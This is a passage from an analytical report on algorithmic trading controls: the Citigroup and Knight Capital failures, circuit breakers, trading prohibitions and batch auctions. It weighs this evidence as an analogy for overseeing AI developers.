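| Final confirmation | Displayed the remaining total | The trader accepted $196 billion |
| Suspensions in CitiSmart | Four automatic controls | Stopped $163 billion after those orders had begun to trade |
| Price-move limit, one of those four | 15%; it was 5% until March 2020 | Suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion |
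| Monitoring of Citigroup's own orders | Replacement team on duty | Nobody passed on the alerts |
| Independent monitoring | Most alerts filtered out | Emailed 20 minutes too late |

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since May 2013, so the firm had understood the risk for nine years without installing the same protection in Europe. Citigroup had also loosened the price-move limit when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

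Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in Europe, cut the single-order limit to $250 million, restored the 5% price limit and extended the block on orders above 95% of average daily volume. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket. The basket limit is still loose, though, because a trader who meant to sell $58 million could enter an order nearly 70 times as large without reaching it, and would have to rely on the other blocks to catch the error.

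### The warnings Citigroup had already received

The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its controls were weak. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including those in PTE. They warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. When the firm assessed itself for the PRA in March 2021, it found weaknesses under all 11 headings the regulator had listed and planned 59 corrective actions.

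In a minor incident in November 2020, a trader on the same type of desk had also closed a pop-up warning that pointed to a real fault. The trader later explained that such warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders learn to dismiss warnings when harmless ones are common, so adding more soft blocks to a badly designed window can make each one less effective.

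An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 closely resembled Knight's. Citigroup had asked its technology staff to switch off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the check for duplicate orders. The router later began sending about 600 orders a second for one share, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The same bug had disabled the control that should have alerted Citigroup, so it was the exchange that noticed the problem.

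The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviewers identified, but it considered the failures more serious because the firm had been warned. It also criticized the firm for testing its systems one at a time and never testing the whole path an order took through them.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, then fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million. The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London, but BaFin still held it responsible for the design of the system (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

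Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. Its three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the loss, at the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. The fines were a much stronger financial incentive than Knight's penalty, although they came two years after the trades.

### How typical are these failures?

Reviews of firms that have not had an accident suggest that most have the required controls but that a substantial number manage them poorly. These reviews are better evidence of how common such gaps are than the two accidents at Knight Capital and Citigroup, which cannot show how many other firms have them.

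The broadest review of pre-trade controls is the 2024 one by ESMA and the national regulators. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that ESMA found most firms had such controls but did not always run them well.

ESMA's summary does not give the share of firms behind either finding. If a tenth of firms had weak controls, the regulator could deal with them individually, but if nearly half did, the rules themselves would probably be unclear or too hard to follow. ESMA responded with guidance for all firms, which suggests it thought unclear rules were at least part of the problem.

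The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers a much smaller group, ten proprietary trading firms, in more detail. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested further data and met the firms to discuss particular issues. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit. Knight's router lacked this kind of barrier.

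The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed their controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them, and a few were slow to correct problems they had already found. Some that used other companies' algorithms knew little about how the vendors had developed them. At Citigroup, similar problems left a loosened limit in place for two years.

The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will meet the requirements (FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025)). It said it had not sent firms any more data requests since completing the review.

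The sample is limited because it contains no large banks like Citigroup, whose orders pass through many old and separately built systems. The FCA also relied heavily on firms' own documents, so it could have missed a fault that the firms had not thought of. Knight's compliance department had checked that the firm's controls existed and functioned, and a regulator who read its file in early 2012 might have been reassured.

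The PRA's notice gives some evidence that Citigroup was probably not exceptional among banks in having weak controls, though it may have been unusually slow to fix them. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to the firms it supervises about weaknesses in trading controls that it had found across the market in a review, and about the industry's lack of progress in fixing them. It stressed automatic blocks on large trades, the control that Citigroup's European desk later needed most.

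Firms have made some progress. In a 2018 review of algorithmic trading, the FCA found that firms needed to improve how they documented development and testing, and how they identified which of their activities counted as algorithmic trading. By 2025, most of the firms it examined understood the requirements.

### Did the remaining controls limit the damage?

Both firms broke the rules. The accidents would have been smaller if Knight had linked its capital limit to its orders and Citigroup had set suitable hard blocks. This is a fair defense of what the rules require, but a weaker defense of oversight as a whole, which also depends on whether firms comply and whether the regulator makes them. The PRA had identified the general weakness at Citigroup, asked for improvements and received regular progress reports, but the desk still lacked the most important block when the trader made the error.

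The defender can also argue that Citigroup's accident shows the value of having several layers, since its automatic controls stopped $418 billion of the $444 billion basket, or 94%. But that percentage overstates how much selling they prevented, because nobody could have sold $444 billion of European shares in a morning. The algorithm was going to spread the orders over the day whether or not they were a mistake, and it had sold less than 1% of what it received by the time the trader cancelled the basket.

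By a rough calculation, the hard blocks cut Citigroup's mistaken sales by more than half. CitiSmart's algorithm received orders worth $189 billion and sold $1.4 billion. If the $248 billion that the blocks stopped had traded at the same pace, Citigroup would have sold about $1.8 billion more. The suspensions probably helped too, although nearly every order had already begun to trade. The layers limited the damage, but so did the slow algorithm and a trader who happened to check the right screen 11 minutes later.

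The same argument does not work for Knight, where no automatic control stopped the router. Knight bore most of the direct loss because it bought shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply, while the traders on the other side gained. But its orders also distorted prices for other investors. In 75 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The SEC noted that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but it did not estimate the losses of those who got worse prices.

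Knight had not installed an adequate capital limit, even though its own money was at risk and a failure could bankrupt it. Others were protected from most of the loss because Knight, with outside help, could absorb it. If a firm with less capital had made the same mistake, the firms that guaranteed its trades would have had to cover part of the loss.

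## Have the rules made markets safer?

Trading halts have probably made some sudden price collapses smaller, but they have also caused problems. Much less evidence exists about the duties of individual firms, such as testing and order limits, because nobody seems to have isolated their effect. The argument from trading depends on two claims, that the harm trading algorithms do has stayed tolerable (premise 2) and that oversight has kept it tolerable (premise 3).

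### Three meanings of "contained"

Containing harm can mean making failures rarer, reducing the damage each one does, or keeping them within the firm or market where they began. Testing mainly makes failures rarer, while order limits and price bands make them smaller. Exchanges halt shares and futures together so that selling cannot move from one to the other.

A rule can help in one of these ways and hurt in another. Suppose an exchange stops trading in a bank's shares after they fall 5%. The halt makes the failure smaller by keeping the price from falling further for the moment, but it may also spread the failure if shareholders who urgently need cash sell their shares in a second bank instead.

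The number of trading halts does not directly measure how safe markets are. More halts may mean more failures, or just narrower limits that smaller price moves can trigger.

### August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, US markets opened after sharp falls in Asia. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the fund manager BlackRock, called that day the first real chance to judge the reforms that followed the flash crash. Before the open, SPY was already more than 5% below Friday's close and the E-mini had hit its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

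SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. More than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10% below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes. These figures come from the SEC staff's summary, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces.

Exchanges paused trading under limit up–limit down (LULD) 1,278 times that day. Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of exchange-traded funds (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no pauses.

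Funds were vulnerable because arbitrageurs can keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds only if they know what those shares are worth and can trade them. At 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The SEC's chair later said that a fund can trade far from its implied value when the underlying market becomes disorderly or market makers step away (Markets Media). In the opening minutes, the quantity of orders waiting near the best prices for exchange-traded products was more than 90% below normal, while trading volume surged.

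The safeguards then slowed the recovery. LULD bands were twice as wide until 9:45 as afterward, so a price that had fallen in large steps before then had to recover in smaller ones. NYSE Arca, the exchange where many funds are listed, also limited how far a price could move when trading resumed. For example, a fund that fell by 10% twice, from $100 to $81, would need five steps to get back to $100 if each could raise the price by at most 5%. With a five-minute pause before each step, that would take 25 minutes. Financial Advisor reported that the SEC's staff concluded Arca's limits had restricted how quickly funds could rebound and might have caused further delays. Some pauses also came within a minute of trading starting or restarting, according to the fund industry's trade body, ICI.

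*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) examined why trading paused in some funds and not others. Of the 926 funds studied, 231 paused at least once. The paper sorted the funds into quarters by several measures. The quarter with the largest jumps in volume was seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders was five times as likely as the quarter that lost the fewest. Funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least with it. Investors who want to leave the American stock market quickly often sell these broad funds.

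These results explain where the pauses occurred, but they cannot show how far prices would have fallen without them. The morning also tested the halts rather than firms' controls, because it began with bad news, not a faulty program.

The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, although SPY had fallen more than the required 7%. The breaker follows the official S&P 500 index, which fell only 5.2%. The index used Friday's closing price for each share until the New York Stock Exchange opened trading in it, so the breaker applied its rule correctly to old prices. A control can therefore fail because its data is wrong, even when its own design is sound.

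### The four halts of March 2020

In March 2020, fear of COVID-19 triggered the market-wide breaker four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

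At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA reviewed the halts, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and the market makers Citadel Securities and Virtu. The reviewers were therefore judging rules that they ran or traded under. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the breaker worked as intended and appears to have calmed the market without causing harm.

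They had good evidence that the halt mechanism worked. Exchanges promptly stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, which suggests the halts did not drive buyers and sellers away.

The connection to the futures market was weaker. CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during those delays. CME later agreed to reopen index futures five minutes before shares, so that stock traders would have a price to refer to.

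The evidence that the halts calmed the market is less convincing. The working group found that second-to-second movements in quoted prices soon became smaller after trading resumed. But prices usually move most just after the open, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of it, so some calming would have followed anyway. The group's report is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. The group concludes that the movements returned to levels similar to January's, but its detailed analysis shows this mainly for exchange-traded products. Share price movements generally settled at the level of other turbulent days that spring.

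Prices continued to fall after every halt, but that does not mean the halts failed. They were supposed to give people time to think, and investors had good reasons to value companies less as the economy shut down. The effect of the halts is also harder to identify because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on March 15 and announced emergency lending two days later. Share prices reached their low on March 23, the day the Fed promised to buy bonds without a fixed limit.

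*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports costs as well as benefits. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The researchers judged the halts stabilizing overall. They used a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group, but a good comparison group is hard to find for a halt that stops every US share at once.

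The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, came to a similar conclusion in its own study. It found that after trading resumed, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened (Investment Executive). The halts probably gave some buyers time to return, but trading immediately afterward cost investors more.

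By the end of 2025, the current breakers had not halted the US market again. They came fairly close on April 4, 2025, when the S&P 500 fell about 6% after the United States announced broad new tariffs. The next trading day, Japan's exchange briefly paused index futures, and South Korea's exchange suspended computerized sell programs for five minutes.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt can make a fall in prices worse if traders expect it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Someone who planned to sell gradually may sell everything at once for fear of being unable to sell later. Those sales push the price toward the level that triggers the halt, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

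In a simplified version of the argument, *c* is the extra cost per share of selling immediately instead of gradually, *L* is the loss per share a trader expects from being shut out of the market, and *p* is the probability of a halt. The trader sells immediately if:

*pL* > *c*

If selling early costs an extra 10 cents a share and being shut out would cost $1, the trader sells early once the probability of a halt exceeds 10%. Each trader who sells early makes a halt more likely for everyone else. A longer halt increases the loss from being shut out (*L*), so it gives traders a stronger reason to rush.

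*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, adds borrowing to the theory. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk while the market is closed, so they reduce it beforehand. In the model, volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The authors report market data that fit this prediction. They conclude that a circuit breaker can still help investors overall if much of the trading it interrupts is irrational speculation.

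The first market-wide halt in the United States, on October 27, 1997, fits the theory. The Dow triggered a half-hour halt at 2:36 p.m., when it was down 350 points, or about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points and triggered a halt for the rest of the day. Economists Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders sped up their activity as a halt became more likely. According to the summary in Moise and Flaherty's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), the order book held plenty of orders until the first halt, but traders then withdrew them.

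China's experience was worse. Its circuit breaker took effect on January 1, 2016, with a 15-minute halt if the CSI 300 share index fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Both halts were triggered on the first trading day, January 4 (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*). After the 15-minute halt, the index took only a few minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On January 7 it reached that threshold within about two minutes of reopening, and the day's trading ended before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

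A likely explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the market closed for the day. The small gap between the two thresholds made this worse, because once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market until the next morning. The American thresholds in 1997 were also close together, at about 4.5% and 7%. The current ones are much further apart, and only the last closes the market for the day.

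Chinese shares were falling for reasons besides the breaker. The currency was weakening, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices fell further after regulators removed the breaker, and the main Shanghai index lost more than a fifth of its value that month. But the speed of the final moves on January 4 and 7 is hard to explain without the magnet effect.

The MWCB Working Group saw no evidence of the magnet effect in March 2020. It argued that prices had not been drawn specifically to 7%, because they kept falling after each halt. This is weak evidence, since the theory is mainly about how traders behave before a halt. March 11 is better evidence against a strong effect, because the S&P 500 fell 6.07% that day without reaching the threshold. On three of the four days with halts, futures had already fallen 5% overnight, so there was little time to see whether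 selling accelerated near the threshold. The most reasonable conclusion is that widely spaced thresholds and short halts produce less of a rush than China's rules did, though the effect may still sometimes occur in the United States.

### Studies of halts in single securities

Halts in single securities happen often enough to allow larger studies. Guillaumie and colleagues, economists at ESMA, examined circuit breakers on EU trading venues between April and December 2016, using a sample of 10,000 financial instruments. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt than before it, and the halts did not harm how prices take in new information, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

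Volatility often falls after an extreme moment even without a trading halt, so a drop after a halt does not alone show how much the halt contributed. A halt should work best when prices have moved because orders were temporarily missing. If a company has announced a large loss, a halt only delays the fall in its share price.

The study also found that when the main exchange halted trading in a share, trading in that share on smaller venues dropped drastically, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. The economists call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. It helps contain a collapse, since there is little trading at bad prices elsewhere, but an investor who needs to sell during the halt has almost no one to sell to.

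American exchanges introduced the pilot circuit breakers for single shares in three stages between June 2010 and June 2011, so researchers could compare shares that had the protection with shares that did not have it yet. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak found that the breakers reduced extreme price moves but made prices less efficient. Their study is some of the best evidence that a post-crash rule made failures smaller, because both groups of shares were exposed to the same news and economy.

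The evidence on LULD, which replaced those breakers, is more mixed. SEC economists Moise and Flaherty compared its first two phases with the last months of the older system. They also used canceled trades to estimate the number of trades at clearly wrong prices.

| | Older breakers, December 2012–April 2013 | LULD, June–August 2013 | LULD, May–August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses per day, Tier 1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
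| Pauses per day, Tier 2 | 0.49 | LULD did not yet apply | 29.19 |
| Canceled trades compared with the older breakers | | Fewer | More |

Pauses became rarer in the large, heavily traded shares of Tier 1 but about 60 times as common in Tier 2. Some of the increase probably came from poor reference prices for thinly traded securities when the market opened, a problem that a later amendment addressed. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Tier 2 shares had become more dangerous.

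Surprisingly, LULD did not reduce canceled trades overall, even though it blocks trades at extreme prices. The bands were sometimes wider than the thresholds for canceling a trade, and exchanges also cancel trades for other reasons. Cancellations did fall in the summer of 2013, but they also fell in Tier 2, where LULD did not yet apply. Something else must therefore have changed as well, so the decline is not clear evidence for LULD.

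The two economists also found that after 83% of Tier 1 pauses in 2013 and 87% in 2014, prices returned to near their previous level within a minute of trading resuming. By their figures, the 2014 period contained only about 16 such pauses. Most pauses seem to have caught temporary shortages of orders, which is when a pause is most useful. But the 15-second limit state was supposed to resolve these shortages without a pause.

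Pauses can also disturb other securities. Moise and Flaherty cite a 2009 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that related shares became more expensive to trade when trading in one share stopped. This problem was more severe for the funds in August 2015.

### Markets with weaker or different controls

Another, rougher test is to compare American shares with markets that lack the same trading halts. Guillaumie and colleagues list the flash crash alongside sudden price moves in US government bonds in October 2014 and in the pound in October 2016, though they warn that currency markets behave very differently from securities markets.

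On October 15, 2014, the interest rate on 10-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and returned to about its previous level within 12 minutes. The fall corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.5%, very large for such a bond in so short a time. The bonds themselves trade without price bands like those of LULD. High-frequency firms did more than half of the trading. A joint report by five US agencies found no single cause for the swing.

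The pound fell about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, and quickly recovered much of the loss. No common circuit breaker covers currencies, but CME paused its sterling futures. According to a report by central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements, the pause may have made the fall worse, because some currency dealers relied on futures prices and withdrew when those prices disappeared. In May 2010, by contrast, a five-second pause in CME's E-mini futures appears to have brought buyers back.

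Crypto markets crashed on October 10, 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell more than 10%, and some smaller tokens briefly lost most of their value on some platforms. Many traders had borrowed heavily. A trader who buys $10,000 of bitcoin with $1,000 of their own money loses all of it if the price falls 10%, so the platform sells the holding automatically before that point. Those sales lower the price further and force the platform to sell other traders' holdings. Platforms closed more than $19 billion of positions in a day, with no market-wide trading halt.

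| Event | Common trading halt | Largest move | Recovery | What else differed from US shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, August 2015 | LULD and market-wide breaker | S&P 500 fund down 7.8% | Above its opening price within 10 minutes | |
| US Treasuries, October 2014 | None for the bonds | Interest rate down 0.16 points | Almost complete within 12 minutes | Exceptionally heavy trading in normal times |
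| Sterling, October 2016 | None for the currency, but CME paused futures | Down about 9% | Much of it within minutes | Few traders active at midnight |
| Crypto, October 2025 | None | Bitcoin down more than 10%, some tokens far more | Partial | Heavy borrowing, round-the-clock trading |

The Treasury and sterling markets show that a market can recover quickly without a common halt. Buyers return when a price is obviously too low because they expect to profit. The crypto crash suggests that this is less reliable when falling prices force borrowers to sell, since further drops then lead to more selling.

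None of these comparisons isolates the effect of halts. US shares fell only 2.7% on the day of the crypto crash, but the tariff announcement came after the stock market had closed, so there was no trading for LULD or the market-wide breaker to halt. Central banks also affect the comparison, because investors know the Federal Reserve can buy Treasuries in a crisis, while no central bank supports bitcoin.

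The four events also can't show how often each market fails, because all of them made the news for a collapse or jump in prices. If an unregulated market had one crash in 20 years and a regulated one had three, the unregulated market might look worse because its one crash was more dramatic. A fair comparison would count every sudden price move in each market over the same period, measured against how much that market's prices normally change.

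### Premise 2: has the harm stayed within tolerable bounds?

So far, the harm has mostly been tolerable. The worst accidents cost their firms tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Many investors traded at bad prices, and few of them got their money back. But in both the flash crash and August 2015, prices recovered most of their sudden losses the same day, and neither event led to a wider financial crisis.

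There is no good evidence that failures have become rarer. Firms seldom publish errors they catch, and outsiders usually learn the details only after a large loss or a fine. A change in the number of known cases could also reflect how actively regulators investigate. The controls at Knight and Citigroup failed after regulators had introduced rules for such controls.

Failures still spread between securities, as they did from shares to funds in 2015, but they have not spread in a lasting way to banks, clearing firms or the wider economy. Premise 2 is therefore true if "contained" means that the financial system has survived without lasting damage, unproven if it means that failures have become less frequent, and false if it means that failures stay where they start.

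Even if the rules have made markets safer so far, the record is short, and the largest accident in it may be much smaller than the largest one possible. A software fault nearly bankrupted Knight Capital. A similar fault at a weaker firm, or at several firms using the same software, could have imposed much larger losses on others.

### Premise 3: did oversight keep it there?

The United States has not had another crash quite like that of May 2010, and defenders of the rules may want to count this in their favor. It is weak evidence because such crashes were always rare. If they occur independently and on average once every *T* years, the probability of having none in *t* years is:

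*P* = *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

The table gives this probability for the 16 years since the flash crash.

| Average time between crashes | Probability of none in 16 years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 4% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 45% |
| 40 years | 67% |

Suppose the rules reduced the average frequency of crashes from once in 10 years to once in 20. Sixteen years without a crash would be a little over twice as likely as before, which should persuade a doubtful reader only slightly. This evidence is lost if August 2015 counts as a second crash.

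The flash crash also casts some doubt on premise 3. The market recovered most of its losses within about 20 minutes, before any of the later reforms existed. One existing control, CME's five-second pause, probably helped, but bargain hunters did most of the buying, and they would have had the same reason to buy under any rules. Firms may also prevent many accidents because they fear losing their own money, although that fear did not lead Knight to install an adequate limit.

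The case for halts rests on more than the quiet years. Price bands would clearly have prevented some of the worst trades of 2010, and the staged introduction of the single-share breakers is good evidence that halts reduce extreme moves. The evidence against halts is that China had to abandon its breaker within a week and that funds recovered slowly in 2015. Halts help when they are brief, use current prices and cover closely related markets together.

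No study seems to separate the effect of the duties on firms from everything else that changed. RTS 6 applied to firms across the EU from the same day in January 2018, which left no similar group of European firms without it. MiFID II changed many other market rules that day, so comparing accidents before and after would mix the effects of all these changes. There are also too few known accidents for a reliable count.

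Individual cases show that particular controls can work, such as the basket limit that would have stopped Citigroup's order. But a control is evidence that the rules work only if firms would not have installed it without them. Premise 3 is therefore partly supported for trading halts but mostly untested for the firm-level duties, the part of the regime most like what governments might ask of AI developers.

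Regulators could reduce this uncertainty. ESMA already expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control triggers. If supervisors collected these counts and recorded each blocked order's size and whether the trader intended it, they could estimate how many serious errors the controls stop. They could also introduce future changes in stages, as American exchanges did with the first single-stock circuit breakers.

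## How much of the regime is oversight and how much is prohibition?

The trading rules combine oversight with prohibition, although the argument from trading treats oversight as an alternative to prohibition. Regulators in the United States and Europe never banned algorithmic trading or its high-frequency form. EU lawmakers preferred "a combination of measures and specific risk controls", according to the preamble to MiFID II, which ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) quotes. But U.S. and European authorities have outlawed particular practices and bar many firms from trading without a license.

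### Unfiltered access

The Market Access Rule ended unfiltered, or "naked", access, in which clients' orders skipped the broker's checks. When the SEC (2010) adopted the rule, its chair, Mary Schapiro, compared the practice to lending a car to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive alone.

Unfiltered orders were common. The SEC cited an estimate that they made up 38% of US share trading, although one broker that commented on the proposal gave a range of 10% to 38%. The SEC worried about how many orders a faulty program could send before anyone noticed. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

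The ban applied to a type of connection, and the programs that used it remained lawful. A hedge fund could keep the same algorithm as long as its orders passed through the broker's checks, which slowed them slightly. Nearly everyone who commented on the proposal supported its aim.

### Stub quotes

In November 2010 the SEC (2010) approved a ban on stub quotes, the placeholder prices at which some investors had sold shares for one cent that May. Market makers must now quote close to the best prices in the market. For shares in the circuit-breaker pilot, the limit was 8%, widening to 20% near the open and close. For other listed shares, it was 30%. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the firm had to replace it.

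If the best bid for a pilot share is $40, a market maker must bid at least $36.80, which is 8% below the best bid. An exchange can enforce this by comparing the two prices, without knowing anything about the market maker's program. The SEC received no comments on the proposal. The rule does not guarantee that a falling market will have enough buyers, because a bid at $36.80 may be for only a few shares.

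### Spoofing

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them) in American futures markets, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans similar conduct. Other traders read the order book to judge supply and demand, so false orders lead them to trade at worse prices. Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing.

Canceling an order is lawful in itself. Market makers cancel most of their orders because they replace their quotes whenever the market moves. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the trader intended when placing the order, which is much harder than checking whether a quote is within 8% of another price.

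A program's design can supply proof of a trader's intent. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first person tried under the American ban on spoofing. His programs placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then quickly canceled the large ones. On CME's markets, about 36% of his small orders traded, but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones did. The programmer who built the software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. A judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison.

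### Licensing

A licensing law prohibits an activity for everyone who has no license. MiFID II exempts many people who trade only with their own money from needing authorization, but not high-frequency traders. They need authorization from a national regulator, which examines their managers, owners, capital and organization.

The ban on trading without a license applies to firms, not to programs. Any firm that meets the conditions can get a license and then introduce new algorithms without having the regulator approve each one. But supervision depends heavily on the ban. A regulator can demand test records and a validation report from a firm partly because it can take away the firm's right to trade.

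American law is less uniform. A firm must register as a broker-dealer to join a stock exchange, but a firm that trades only futures, and only with its own money, generally doesn't have to register with the CFTC. In 2015 the agency tried unsuccessfully to make some algorithmic traders in this group register.

### Order ratios, price steps and speed bumps

Regulators and exchanges also use milder restraints, which make some kinds of trading slower or more expensive without forbidding them. European exchanges must limit how many messages each member sends compared with how often it trades. For each instrument, the exchange calculates:

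ratio = (messages about orders ÷ trades) − 1

A member that sends 5,000 messages and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 99. The exchange also calculates a ratio based on volume and sets the maximum for both.

American exchanges have adopted message limits and penalties of their own. In the fall of 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on dollar interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and disconnected repeat offenders, according to commissioner Rostin Behnam's statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

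These ratios protect an exchange's computers from overload, but they are a poor test of whether a program is dangerous. A careful market maker in a quiet share may update its quotes thousands of times between trades. Knight Capital's faulty router would probably have had a low ratio, because so many of its orders traded.

A minimum price step, or tick size, stops traders from improving on each other's prices by trivial amounts. If a pension fund bids $20.00 for a share and the step is one cent, a fast trader must bid at least $20.01 to get ahead of it. If the step were a hundredth of a cent, a bid of $20.0001 would be enough. EU rules set the step according to a share's price and how often it trades. But a step that is too large keeps the gap between buying and selling prices wide and makes traders race to be first in the queue at each price.

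A speed bump is a deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, according to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. This makes trading fairer for slower investors because IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader takes advantage of them. But the delay is far too short for a person to notice a malfunction, so it does little to contain a faulty program.

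### Frequent batch auctions

Some economists would rather change the market than supervise the algorithms. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the race for speed on continuous trading, in which an exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose holding an auction every tenth of a second instead.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of SPY, the S&P 500 fund, at $400.00. The E-mini future jumps in Chicago, and SPY is now worth $400.09. The market maker tries to withdraw the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten firms are equally fast, chance decides whose message arrives first. With *N* firms, the probability that the market maker loses is:

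(*N* − 1)/*N*

Here it is 90%, so the market maker expects to lose $81 of the $90 at stake. It has to recover that money from other investors by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices.

Investing in speed doesn't remove the problem. Using data from 2005 to 2011, Budish and colleagues found that the median duration of price discrepancies between the E-mini and SPY fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting one barely changed. They estimated that this pair alone offered about $75 million a year in such profits.

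In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second and then trades them all at one price. The nine rivals now have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $400.09, and the market maker usually has time to cancel. If auctions are *τ* apart and one firm is faster than another by a time *δ*, its speed helps only when news arrives in a short window of length *δ* before the auction, which happens a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the time. An advantage of a tenth of a millisecond would matter for one piece of news in a thousand.

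Batch auctions could also make programs safer. When a firm can win a trade by being microseconds faster, it has a reason to leave out any check that slows its program down. If a batch auction gives the firm a tenth of a second to respond, it has time to run the check. The exchange doesn't need access to the firm's code, and regulators don't need to prove anyone's intent.

### Objections to batch auctions

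Batches this short would probably not prevent a flash crash. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) models how large orders move prices, and the model implies that such short batches would do little to stabilize markets.

Auctions would need to be five minutes to an hour apart to reduce the price impact of an order worth 1% to 10% of a day's volume. The mutual fund's sale in May 2010 was an order of that size, at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume.

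Waiting also has drawbacks. Prices can't respond to news between auctions, and *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) stresses that even the most impatient traders have to wait for the next one. Many of Europe's existing periodic auctions also take their prices from continuous markets, so they could not easily replace those markets. Aldridge reports that in a 2019 ESMA review, 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere.

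The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with Korean ones. After the change, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and trading costs rose, as Budish and his coauthors would predict. In the sample's less heavily traded shares, other savings canceled out the increase.

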